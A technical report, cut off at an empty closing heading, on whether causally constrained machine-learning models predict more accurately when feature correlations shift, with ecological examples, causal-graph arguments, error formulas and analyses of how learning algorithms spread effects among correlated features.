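# Do causally constrained machine-learning models predict better when correlations between features change?

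## Collinearity, causal graphs and the question at issue

A machine-learning model is fitted to past data and predicts an outcome from input variables, called features. Features are usually correlated to some extent, and a model that relies on those correlations can make wrong predictions when they change. Ecologists face this problem when they forecast the effects of climate change. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2012), in *Collinearity*, describe a region where warmer places get less rain and only rainfall limits plant growth. A regression fitted there may well include temperature as a proxy for rainfall, either alongside rainfall or instead of it. If temperature then rises while rainfall stays the same, plant growth should not change, but the regression predicts that it will.

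In a hypothetical example, rainfall and temperature are each scaled to variance 1, their correlation is −0.8, and growth rises by one unit for each unit of rain. A regression of growth on temperature alone then has a slope of −0.8, so it forecasts a loss of 0.8 units of growth for one unit of warming, when the true loss is zero.

Someone who knows that temperature does not affect growth in this region can leave it out of the model. Researchers disagree about whether such causal knowledge makes predictions more reliable in general, partly because different fields use similar words for different things.

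### Changes in the features, changes in the outcome

Collinearity is correlation among a model's features. Dormann and colleagues trace it to several sources. Features may reflect one underlying quantity, as an insect's body length and weight both reflect its size. They may be shares of a whole, like the sand, silt and clay in a soil, so that more of one means less of another. They may also be correlated by chance in a small sample.

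None of this harms prediction much while the correlations hold, but often they don't. According to Dormann and colleagues, correlations between climate variables differ between ecological zones, and over decades they can drift by 0.2 or even change sign. Strong correlations with a causal link behind them tend to be steadier. For example, the correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air is around 0.8 and fluctuates by only about 0.1.

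A collinearity shift is a difference between the feature correlations in the training data and those at deployment, meaning the place or time where people use the model. Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, measure it by writing out the two correlation matrices, taking the absolute difference for each pair of features, and averaging. For *p* features:

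$$\text{collinearity shift} = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| r_{ij}^{\text{train}} - r_{ij}^{\text{deploy}} \right|$$

If three features have pairwise correlations of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 in training and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at deployment, the absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the shift is their average, 0.2. An average can hide a large change in one pair. The 19 climate variables from which Feng and colleagues drew their features form 171 pairs, so a change of 0.8 in one pair would alter the average by less than 0.005.

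Feng and colleagues distinguish collinearity shift from the degree of collinearity in the training data, which can be high without any shift, and from environmental novelty, which is the distance between the conditions at deployment and those in training. A warming scenario can easily bring both novelty and a collinearity shift, since it may produce temperatures nobody has recorded in the region as well as new combinations of temperature and rain.

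Prediction is in-distribution when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Models are usually tested on cases held out at random from one dataset. This test is in-distribution, so the feature correlations in the test cases match those in training, and the test does not measure how well a model predicts after a collinearity shift.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms for how out-of-distribution cases differ. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the distribution of the outcome given those features stays the same. The paper's example is a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. In a concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the features changes, as when a revised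 treatment protocol alters outcomes for patients with the same readings. Strict definitions of concept shift also hold the distribution of the features fixed, but this report uses the term more loosely because the two distributions often change together in practice.

A collinearity shift is a change in the features' joint distribution. It can be hard to notice because each feature may keep the same distribution while only the dependence between features changes. A check that examines one feature at a time will then miss the shift, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates with two features.

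Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on which features the model has. In the plant example, suppose the correlation between rain and temperature weakens from −0.8 to −0.2. This is a covariate shift for a model with both features, because the distribution of growth given rain and temperature does not change. For a model with only temperature, it is a concept shift, because expected growth now falls by 0.2 per unit of temperature instead of 0.8.

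In machine learning, "correlation shift" usually means a change in the correlation between a feature and the outcome. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the example of a hair-colour classifier that misclassifies a blond man because most men in its training data had dark hair. Correlation shift in this sense differs from a collinearity shift, in which the correlations between features change, but the two can occur together.

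### Four small causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, without forming loops. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its direct causes, or parents. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) defines each variable as a function of its parents and a random disturbance. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a chosen value and leaving the other functions unchanged. The substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows. For example, an analyst who leaves out the arrow from temperature to growth assumes that warming alone would not affect growth.

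An effect estimate is the average change in a fitted model's prediction per unit change in one feature, with the other features held fixed. In a linear regression, it is the feature's coefficient. Whether the estimate for a feature X matches X's true effect on an outcome Y depends on where a third variable Z sits in the causal graph. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) covers the possible positions, four of which matter most here.

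When Z is a direct cause of Y and unconnected to X, including it leaves the estimate for X unbiased and usually makes it more precise. When Z is a confounder, a variable that affects both X and Y, the estimate is biased unless Z is included. When Z is a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y, including it removes that part of the effect from the estimate. When Z is a collider, a variable affected by both X and Y, including it creates a false association between them and biases an estimate that would otherwise be correct.

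The table gives the arithmetic for the simplest linear version of each graph, in which every variable is the sum of its direct causes plus independent noise of variance 1. The last column is the variance in Y that the regression leaves unexplained.

| Position of Z | Arrows | True total effect of X | Estimate without Z | Estimate with Z | Unexplained variance, without Z and with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
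| Direct cause | X → Y, Z → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Confounder | Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Mediator | X → Z, Z → Y, X → Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Collider | X → Y, X → Z, Y → Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0.5 |

In every row, adding Z improves prediction on data like the training data. In the collider row, it also reduces the estimated effect of X to zero. An algorithm that selects variables only by in-distribution accuracy will therefore include all four, and the accuracy figures will not show which of them worsened the effect estimate.

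### The backdoor criterion

Adjusting for a variable, which in the simplest case means including it in the regression, can introduce bias even if the variable comes before X and correlates with both X and Y. Analysts long adjusted for all such variables as a rule of thumb. Cinelli and colleagues give a counterexample in which the variable affects neither X nor Y. One hidden cause affects both the variable and X, and another affects both the variable and Y. The variable is therefore a collider between the two hidden causes, and adjusting for it introduces bias where there was none.

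Pearl's backdoor criterion replaces the rule of thumb with a test on the graph. A set of variables is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if it contains no direct or indirect effect of X and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks that path, unless two arrows on the path meet at the variable. Such a variable blocks the path by itself, as long as the analyst adjusts neither for it nor for any of its effects. Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that back-door paths carry spurious association, while paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the effect, so blocking the back-door paths leaves only the effect.

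Pearl's 1995 paper opens with an example in which farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms, which damage oats. They decide whether to fumigate partly by how many eelworms they had last year. Last year's count also affects how many worms are in the soil before treatment and how many birds are around to eat them. Fumigation and the number of worms beforehand determine how many remain after treatment. The surviving worms and the birds determine how many worms there are at the end of the season. The oat yield depends directly on fumigation and on the number of worms after treatment and at the end of the season.

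What should an analyst adjust for to learn the total effect of fumigation on yield? Every back-door path leaves fumigation through last year's eelworm count, so that count alone blocks them all, and it is no effect of fumigation. It meets the criterion. The count after treatment does not, because fumigation changes it. (In Pearl's version nobody knows last year's count, which makes the problem harder; suppose here that the farmers kept records.)

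### Two meanings of "causally constrained"

The eelworm graph also shows an ambiguity in the literature. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) calls a model causally constrained when its features are chosen using the backdoor criterion. The aim is to estimate one effect, or a few, correctly. In the oat example, such a model has two features, fumigation and last year's count.

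Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start instead from the outcome. They use the fact that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes on other variables. Under this approach, the constrained model contains every direct cause: fumigation, the worms after treatment and the worms at the end of the season.

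The two models share only fumigation as a feature. The backdoor model estimates the whole benefit of fumigating. In the model built from direct causes, the coefficient on fumigation leaves out the benefit that comes from killing worms, which is presumably the main reason farmers fumigate. But the model built from direct causes is more stable in a district with more birds. Last year's count no longer predicts the same infestation there, so the distribution of yield given fumigation and last year's count changes, and the backdoor model faces a concept shift. The distribution of yield given its direct causes stays the same. Peters and colleagues note that, in general, replacing direct causes with indirect ones, or omitting some direct causes, can destroy this stability.

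The property that matters for prediction is invariance. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of the outcome given those features is the same in training and at deployment. The direct causes form an invariant set under the right conditions, but other sets can be invariant too. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, sketch a graph of skin cancer with two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The patient populations differ in skin tone, which alters how one of the symptoms presents. The causes alone are invariant. The causes together with the other symptom are also invariant, provided that symptom has not shifted, and this larger set may predict better.

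The causes recorded in a dataset are not always invariant either. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) notes that a shift in an unrecorded cause can change the outcome's distribution given the recorded ones, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the features that researchers label causal from the full set of causes of the outcome. This distinction matters a great deal when interpreting tests with real data.

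### What would count as a yes

The comparison is between a causally constrained model and an unconstrained model trained on the same cases. The first can be constrained in either sense, or in a wider sense that covers models whose training objective encodes the causal assumption. The unconstrained model receives every available feature and is fitted only to predict well on data like its training data. The question is whether the constrained model predicts the outcome more accurately at deployment when feature correlations there differ from those in training.

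Predicting more accurately in a new domain is a stricter standard than predicting more stably. A domain here is a population, place or period with its own data distribution. For each model it tests, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports accuracy in the new domain and the shift gap, which is that accuracy minus accuracy in the training domain. A model that goes from 70% to 69% has a better shift gap than one that goes from 85% to 80%, but hardly anyone would choose it. A smaller loss of accuracy is evidence that a constrained model is more stable, but the model predicts better only if it is more accurate in the new domain than the alternative.

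Effect estimates need to be judged separately from predictions. An estimate is stable if refitting the model in the new domain would give about the same number, and correct if it matches the causal effect it is meant to measure. A model's estimates can meet both criteria even if the model predicts worse than another.

Interpreting a comparison also requires knowing what else changed along with the correlations. In the collider graph of the table, X and Z correlate at about 0.82. Suppose someone starts setting Z by hand at deployment, without regard to X or Y. The correlation drops to zero, and the ecologists' measure registers a large collinearity shift. But Z also no longer carries information about Y, so the outcome's distribution given X and Z has changed too. If a constrained model that leaves Z out predicts better here, it does so under a concept shift. To show that causal constraints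 protect against changed feature correlations as such, it would have to predict better while the outcome's distribution given all the features stayed fixed. This is harder, because an unconstrained model that has learned that distribution correctly remains correct when the correlations change, at least for the combinations of features its training data covered.

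## How a change in feature correlations becomes prediction error

A model can have the wrong coefficients and still predict well if the errors cancel. When two features rise and fall together, a coefficient that is too low on one can make up for a coefficient that is too high on the other. After a collinearity shift, the features no longer move together in the same way, so the errors stop cancelling.

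### The excess error of a linear model

Take an outcome that is a linear function of the features plus noise, with the same function in training and at deployment. Let *d* be the coefficient error, meaning the fitted coefficients minus the true ones. For a case with features *x*, the prediction misses the noiseless outcome by the sum of the features weighted by *d*. If the features have mean zero, the average square of this miss depends only on *d* and on S′, the covariance matrix of the features at deployment:

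$$\text{excess error} = E\left[(d^\top x)^2\right] = d^\top S' d$$

This is the mean squared error minus the part due to noise. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) evaluate models by the same quantity in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*.

Suppose there are two features with variance 1 and correlation *r*. The true effects are 1 and 0, so only X1 matters, but the fitted effects are 0.5 and 0.5. Half of X1's effect has gone to X2, which is an example of spillover: the assignment of part of one feature's effect to another feature correlated with it. The coefficient error is (−0.5, 0.5), and the formula gives

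$$0.25 + 0.25 - 2(0.25)r = 0.5(1 - r)$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the excess error is 0.05. With noise of variance 1, the mean squared error would be 1.05 instead of 1, a difference that is easy to miss in a test on held-out cases. With the same coefficients, the excess error rises to 0.5 if the correlation falls to 0, and to 0.95 if the correlation reverses to −0.9.

This model's error grows because it is always half the difference between X2 and X1, and the variance of that difference rises from 0.2 when the features correlate at 0.9 to 2 when they are uncorrelated. Training data in which the features rarely differ much contain little information about how to divide the effect between them, and a wrong division adds little error there. When the correlation weakens, the data contain more information about the correct division, and a wrong one adds more error.

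Changes in the features' averages also affect the error, and when they occur, the matrix of average products of the features replaces S′. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.9 and X2's average rises by two standard deviations while X1's stays the same, as temperature might rise without any change in rainfall. The predictions are then too high by 1 on average, and the excess error is 1.05, which is more than a complete reversal of the correlation causes in this example.

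The same pattern appears in more complicated models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that a model's out-of-distribution error follows a similar trend to a measure of how much the model has learned from a spurious feature. This holds in both linear regression and random-features models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer.

### Errors from limited data

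Ordinary least squares does not systematically split effects in this way. If the outcome really is linear in the features, its coefficients are right on average. But each dataset gives somewhat different estimates, and under collinearity they vary most in how they divide the effect. With *n* training cases, noise variance σ² and training covariance S, the coefficient errors have a covariance of about σ²S⁻¹/*n*. Averaging the excess error over them gives

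$$\text{expected excess error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{trace}(S^{-1}S')$$

Without a shift, the trace equals the number of features, here 2. If the correlation falls from 0.9 in training to 0 at deployment, the trace rises to 2/0.19, or about 10.5. If it reverses to −0.9, the trace is about 19. With 100 training cases and a noise variance of 1, the expected excess error is therefore 0.02 without a shift, about 0.11 when the correlation falls to 0, and about 0.19 when it reverses.

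Someone who knows that X2 has no effect can leave it out. A regression on X1 alone has an expected excess error of about 0.01 at every correlation. When the correlation has dropped to 0, leaving out X2 reduces the expected excess error as much as having ten times the training data would. The absolute gain is small when data are plentiful. With 10,000 cases, leaving out X2 lowers the error from 0.001 to 0.0001, a difference that would matter in few applications.

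Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. For a wide class of models, the error depends on a trace of the same form, with the covariance matrices replaced by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine the parameters. They also show that plain maximum likelihood, which uses no data from the deployment domain, is optimal up to a constant factor once the sample is large enough. In the linear case with normal noise, maximum likelihood amounts to least squares. The theorem requires a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of the outcome given the features.

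Causal constraints can still help, because this optimality is over methods that must cope with any parameter values in a region. A method that can rely on certain coefficients being zero has an easier problem. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the deployment data move in a direction that has no effect on the outcome, yet the error bound grows with the square of the distance moved. They explain that maximum likelihood does not use the fact that the direction is irrelevant, which is the kind of fact a correct causal graph can supply.

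Tang and colleagues study ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to least squares, when there are more features than training cases. If the deployment data vary mostly in directions that also varied a lot in training, the error is about as low as it would be without a shift. If they vary substantially in directions that hardly varied in training, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases. Principal component regression, which keeps only the combinations of features that vary most, achieves a rate of 1/*n* under such shifts, provided the true effects lie mainly along those combinations.

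The two-feature example does not meet that condition. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum of X1 and X2 is the combination that varies most. A regression on the sum alone reproduces the spillover that caused the original problem, because it gives both features a coefficient of 0.5, however large the sample.

### The cost of leaving out a cause

Now let both features matter, so that the outcome is X1 plus X2 plus noise, and suppose an analyst leaves out X2. At a training correlation of 0.9, the coefficient on X1 becomes 1.9, because X1 also stands in for the missing feature. The model's miss is X2 − 0.9 X1, and at a deployment correlation of *r* its average square is

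$$1 + 0.81 - 1.8r$$

The mean squared error is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.81 at a correlation of 0. The variance of X2 contributes 1 of the 1.81, and no model without X2 can explain it once the features are uncorrelated. The other 0.81 comes from the inflated coefficient on X1. More training data would not reduce either part.

The table compares this case with the earlier ones. The training correlation is 0.9 for all models, the noise variance is 1, and the two middle columns assume 100 training cases.

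| Correlation at deployment | Only X1 matters, effect split equally | Only X1 matters, least squares on both | Only X1 matters, least squares on X1 | Both matter, X2 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.43 |

A wrong constraint can therefore do far more harm than an unnecessary feature. A constraint can do this harm even when the causal graph is correct, because the backdoor criterion leaves out mediators. If X2 is a mediator, 1.9 is the correct total effect of X1 in the training domain. But if X1 no longer affects X2 at deployment, the total effect falls to 1, and a model that still uses 1.9 predicts badly.

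Correlated causes are common in nature. Dormann and colleagues describe a butterfly larva that grows faster in warm weather, partly because warmth speeds its development and partly because its food plant photosynthesises more. Accumulated warmth and leaf activity are closely correlated, but both belong in a model of the larva's size. An analyst who drops one as redundant creates the situation in the last column of the table.

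Still, two correlated features need not both matter. In *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) use the example of ground-glass opacity and consolidation, two signs on lung scans that each predict severe COVID-19. Consolidation has an odds ratio of 1.94 alone but 0.99 in a model with both signs, where ground-glass opacity has an odds ratio of 1.83. A model with only consolidation would rely on its correlation with ground-glass opacity, and it already discriminates less well between patients (a C-index of 0.89 against 0.96). For studies that aim to explain, Gregorich and colleagues advise analysts to choose variables by causal reasoning and to keep confounders however collinear they are.

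### When removing a feature can help

The value of a constraint depends on why the unwanted feature predicts the outcome. Suppose first that the recorded features include every cause of the outcome and none of its consequences. Given the causes, the other features carry no further information about the outcome, so their true coefficients are zero in both domains. A collinearity shift is then purely a covariate shift. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) formally states the corresponding condition, that the same coefficients minimise the error in training and at deployment. The extra features cause no lasting bias here, but they add variance, and some algorithms assign them part of the causes' effects. A constraint can limit both problems, but so can more data and a suitable algorithm.

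A proxy for an unrecorded cause, by contrast, keeps a nonzero coefficient even with unlimited data. Suppose the outcome equals an unrecorded cause of variance 1 plus noise, and a recorded feature, also of variance 1, has a correlation of 0.8 with that cause. The model gives the feature a coefficient of 0.8, which reduces the excess error from 1 to 0.36. If the correlation later falls to zero, the excess error rises to 1.64, which is higher than if the model had left the feature out.

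A smaller drop in correlation doesn't justify removing the proxy, though. The excess error at a new correlation *r* is 1.64 − 1.6*r*, which is below 1, the excess error without the proxy, when *r* is above 0.4. In this linear setting with unchanged variances, keeping the proxy therefore reduces error until its correlation with the missing cause falls below half its training value. A drift of 0.2, the size that Dormann and colleagues observed over decades between climate variables, would not be enough to justify removing it. The analyst may also be unable to detect the change, since nobody has recorded the cause.

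Removing a feature that is a consequence of the outcome, such as the collider that someone starts setting by hand, can help for a similar reason. For both proxies and consequences, the added prediction error comes from a concept shift that may accompany the change in feature correlations.

A model with the right features can still have the wrong functional form. Suppose the outcome is the product of X1 and X2 plus noise, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear model without an interaction term predicts 0.9, the average outcome, for every case. If the correlation falls to 0, the average outcome also falls to 0, so the predictions are too high by 0.9 on average. A causal constraint on the features would not change the model, because it already includes all the causes and nothing else. Ge and colleagues prove that when a model is misspecified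 in this way, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer for the deployment domain, while a version that reweights training cases to resemble that domain can still converge to the best fit.

### Simulations with known causes

Dormann and colleagues tested many methods on data generated from known equations. They used five equations, ranging from a single linear term to a mix of squares and an interaction, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the outcome. For each equation, they generated 100 training sets at each of eight levels of collinearity, for a total of 4,000. Each set had 1,000 cases and 21 features, of which 20 formed four correlated groups of five and one was independent.

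Dormann and colleagues then tested every model on five kinds of data, in which the correlations between features were the same as in training, stronger, weaker, weaker only at high feature values, or absent. They started with 55 variants of the methods and compared 23 in detail, including ordinary regression, penalised regression, decision-tree methods and techniques designed for collinearity.

Most methods predicted very well when the correlations were unchanged, and moderately stronger or weaker correlations made little difference. When the correlations vanished, errors rose and became much more variable, especially after training on highly collinear data. Several methods that had predicted well under similar correlations now predicted poorly, which suggests they had selected the wrong features or estimated the wrong coefficients. The specialised techniques did no better overall than ordinary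 regression or a simple rule for dropping features. Tree-based methods were no more tolerant of collinearity than regression.

The simple rule and ridge regression were among the best methods in the hardest test. The rule finds pairs of features that correlate above a threshold, such as 0.7, and drops the less important of the two, judged by ecological knowledge or by how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself (Dormann and colleagues, supplement). Dormann and colleagues suspect that their design favoured the rule. In four of the five equations, no group contained more than one cause, so the feature that the rule dropped was usually irrelevant. The rule therefore approximated a correct causal constraint without using a graph. In the remaining equation, two groups contained two causes each, so the rule discards a real cause whenever the two causes in a group correlate above the threshold.

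The prediction error of a reference model with the correct equation, in which only the coefficients had to be estimated, stayed close to the noise level in all five tests. This model included the right squares and interactions as well as the right features. Fitting the ordinary regression it was compared with meant finding the few terms that mattered among 21 linear terms, 21 squares and 210 interactions. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of knowing the whole equation, but not how much of that benefit comes from knowing the causes.

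Chen, Liang and Feng come closer to separating the two in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, a preprint revised in 2023. They simulated outcomes with three causes and gave only these causes to linear models and random forests, which average many decision trees. The linear models also included the correct squares and products of these causes. At deployment, they varied the correlation between two of the causes across 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9. In other tests, they moved one cause beyond its training range.

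Errors grew with the size of the collinearity shift for both algorithms, and random forests generally had larger errors than linear models. Every feature was relevant, so no choice of features could have prevented this increase in error. Chen and colleagues report that prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than 0.9, or when one feature increased by 0.4 times its training range. Larger novelty raised errors more than any collinearity shift did, and eventually masked the shift's effect.

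For the linear models, the typical error measured from the noiseless outcome can double and still be small compared with the noise. These simulations used 1,000 training cases and a noise variance of 0.25. In the simplest equation, with high training collinearity, the trace formula gives an expected excess squared error of about 0.001 without a shift and about 0.005 when the correlation reverses from 0.9 to −0.9. The typical error, which is the square root of this excess, slightly more than doubles, but the total squared error, including noise, rises by less than 2%. A correctly specified model with plenty of data therefore loses little accuracy under a collinearity shift, at least while the features stay within the ranges seen in training.

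### Tests on real species

Feng and colleagues measured collinearity shift in real data on 31 mammal species (22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials). They used Maxent, a program that estimates where a species is likely to live by comparing the climate at recorded sightings with the climate at random background points. In the transfer condition, they divided each species' sightings into four geographic blocks, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In the comparison condition, they divided the sightings in a fine checkerboard pattern, so training and test sites had similar climates.

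Feng and colleagues also varied the features, using either up to four climate variables chosen at random or randomly chosen variables that correlated below 0.7. With ten repetitions per species, this came to 4,928 runs. The table gives the estimated effects on three measures of accuracy. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of sites, the true skill statistic is 0 for guessing and at most 1, and sensitivity is the share of known sightings that the model predicts. They rescaled collinearity shift and environmental novelty by their standard deviations.

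| Measure | Transfer to a new block | Avoiding correlated features | Collinearity shift, per rescaled unit | Environmental novelty, per rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True skill statistic | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| AUC | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sensitivity | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The effects of collinearity shift are statistically significant but small. Transfer increased the shift by 1.69 rescaled units, so the estimated effect implies that the shift would account for about 0.03 of the 0.07 loss in the true skill statistic. That may be an overestimate, because the regression behind the last two columns has no term for transfer itself, and the estimated effect may partly reflect other differences between regions. For example, if a competitor lives in only one of two blocks, the species may occupy different climates in each, which is a concept shift.

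Avoiding correlated features had no measurable effect, with or without transfer. Feng and colleagues give two reasons: Maxent's penalty on complexity already reduces the weight of redundant features, and strongly correlated features do not necessarily undergo the largest changes in correlation. They also chose features by imitating common practice, rather than by selecting variables with known effects on the species. A rule that ignores causes may discard a proxy in one run and a real cause in the next, so the gains and losses can cancel. The result is evidence against choosing features by correlation alone, but it does not show whether choosing them by causal knowledge would help.

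*Days of Future Passed* (Estrada-Peña, 2026) tested such models over time, training them on records of four tick species from one decade and checking their predictions against records from later decades, up to 2025. Both Maxent models and boosted regression trees often forecast poorly even when they fitted their own decade very well. Success depended mainly on how fully the training records covered the climates a species can occupy. Estrada-Peña names collinearity shifts as a possible difficulty for such forecasts, but the study's methods include no measure of them. Its main result fits better with the harm from novelty that Chen and colleagues found in simulations than with harm from collinearity shifts.

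## How learning algorithms divide an effect among correlated features

Choosing features from a causal graph does not ensure correct effect estimates, because the chosen features are often correlated. A confounder, for example, is correlated with the feature it affects, and the algorithm has to separate their effects on the outcome. Ordinary least squares does so correctly on average if the outcome is linear in the features. Many machine-learning algorithms introduce some bias to make their predictions vary less from one training set to the next. When features are collinear, this bias often appears as spillover. A causally constrained model with spillover can still lose accuracy when feature correlations change.

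### Measuring effects without coefficients

A linear regression has a coefficient for each feature, but a random forest or a neural network does not. To compare such models, Pichler and Hartig use the average conditional effect. This is the slope of the fitted model's prediction with respect to one feature, averaged over all *N* cases:

$$\text{ACE}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \hat f(x_i)}{\partial x_{ik}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat f(x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik}+h,\dots,x_{ip}) - \hat f(x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik},\dots,x_{ip})}{h}$$

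In practice, one computes the average conditional effect using the right-hand side. For each case, one adds a small amount *h* to feature *k*, leaves the other features alone, and divides the change in the prediction by *h*, then averages the results over the cases. In a linear model with coefficient *b* on the feature, the prediction changes by *bh* in every case, so the average conditional effect is exactly *b*. The finite step also makes the measure usable for decision trees, whose predictions are flat between thresholds and so have a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

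When a feature's effect is nonlinear, its average conditional effect depends on how the feature's values are distributed. Pichler and Hartig simulated a log-normal feature whose effect had a slope of 2 for values below 2 and a slope of 0 above. The average conditional effect was 1.95 in a neural network, while a linear regression estimated a slope of 1.48. Giving more weight to cases in sparse regions brought the network's average to 1.48 as well.

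Feature-importance scores, which are more common, measure how much a model's predictions rely on a feature. They depend on how widely the feature varies as well as on its effect. Many are computed by shuffling one feature's values across cases. When features are strongly collinear, shuffling creates combinations that never occurred in training. Changing the feature by a small amount, such as a tenth of a standard deviation, keeps the inputs much closer to real cases.

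### Where spillover comes from

Suppose again that two features, X1 and X2, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, and that X1 has an effect of 1 and X2 has none.

Ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 have half the penalty of 1 and 0, and they predict almost as well while the features remain strongly correlated. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are 0.725 and 0.225. Their sum is 0.95, so the penalty barely reduces the joint effect, but it shifts almost a quarter of that effect to X2. If the features were uncorrelated, the same penalty would give coefficients of 0.91 and 0.

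The lasso penalises the absolute values of coefficients, so splitting an effect does not reduce the penalty. In this example, with enough data, it would leave X2 at zero and only shrink X1. Elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and the ridge part still spreads effects. Statisticians developed some of these methods to deal with collinearity, but Pichler and Hartig point out in their review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022) that the methods do not necessarily pick the causal feature from a correlated pair.

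Random forests create spillover by making some features unavailable at each split. Each tree repeatedly splits the training cases in two at a threshold on one feature, and predicts the average outcome in each final group. The algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split, which makes the trees less alike and their average more accurate. If each split can use two of five features, X1 is unavailable at 60% of splits, and X2 is available as a substitute at half of those.

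In an extreme version of this, half the models in an ensemble are regressions on X1 alone and half are regressions on X2 alone. The first half have a slope of 1 and the second half a slope of 0.9, so the averaged prediction gives X1 a coefficient of 0.5 and X2 a coefficient of 0.45. A real random forest usually does better, because a tree that can't use X1 at one split can use it at the next.

Forests tend to underestimate effects even when features are not collinear. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) gives an example with ten independent features whose sum determines the outcome. With finite samples, a forest's predictions typically approximate that sum multiplied by a factor below 1.

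Boosted regression trees are fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier trees. A strong feature may therefore absorb the effect of a weaker one, which Pichler and Hartig call causal greediness. A simple form of boosting that updates one coefficient at a time shows how this could happen. Suppose X1 and X2 are standardized features with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is X1 plus half of X2 plus noise. The first step gives X1 a coefficient of 1.45 and leaves X2 at zero. The second raises X2 to 0.095, and the third lowers X1 to 1.36. Each such pair of steps removes 19% of the remaining error in the coefficients, so X1 comes within 0.05 of its true effect after 11 pairs.

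Pichler and Hartig observed the same pattern when they boosted linear models. The estimated effect of X1 started at about 1.5 and that of X2 at about 0, and both then moved to their correct values. So boosting need not cause lasting bias if it runs long enough. But in the example, the first step captures 98% of the variance that the features can explain. An analyst who uses early stopping, the common practice of ending training when predictions no longer improve much, could therefore leave most of X2's effect assigned to X1.

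Early stopping affects neural networks in a similar way. A network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the linear case, gradient descent learns the joint effect of two features 19 times as fast as the difference between their effects when their correlation is 0.9, and 199 times as fast when it is 0.99. In the example where only X1 matters, suppose the correlation is 0.9 and training starts from zero. If training stops when the joint effect has reached 98% of its final value, the difference has reached only 18%, and the coefficients are 0.58 for X1 and 0.40 for the other feature.

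Dropout, another common technique for neural networks, switches off randomly chosen units during training. If it switches off an input, the network has to predict from the correlated input that remains, just as a tree does when a feature is unavailable at a split. For linear regression on features of variance 1, dropping each input with probability *p* and scaling up the rest is equivalent, on average, to a ridge penalty of *p*/(1 − *p*). A dropout rate of 0.3 therefore gives λ = 0.43 and coefficients of 0.50 and 0.31.

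The table collects these results, all for linear models with unlimited data. The last two columns apply the error formula for linear models.

| Mechanism | Coefficient on X1 | Coefficient on X2 | Excess error at correlation 0.9 | Excess error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Average of regressions on one feature each | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
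| Gradient descent, stopped early | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Dropout of inputs, rate 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

When the correlation disappears, the excess error becomes five to ten times as large.

### Tests with plenty of data

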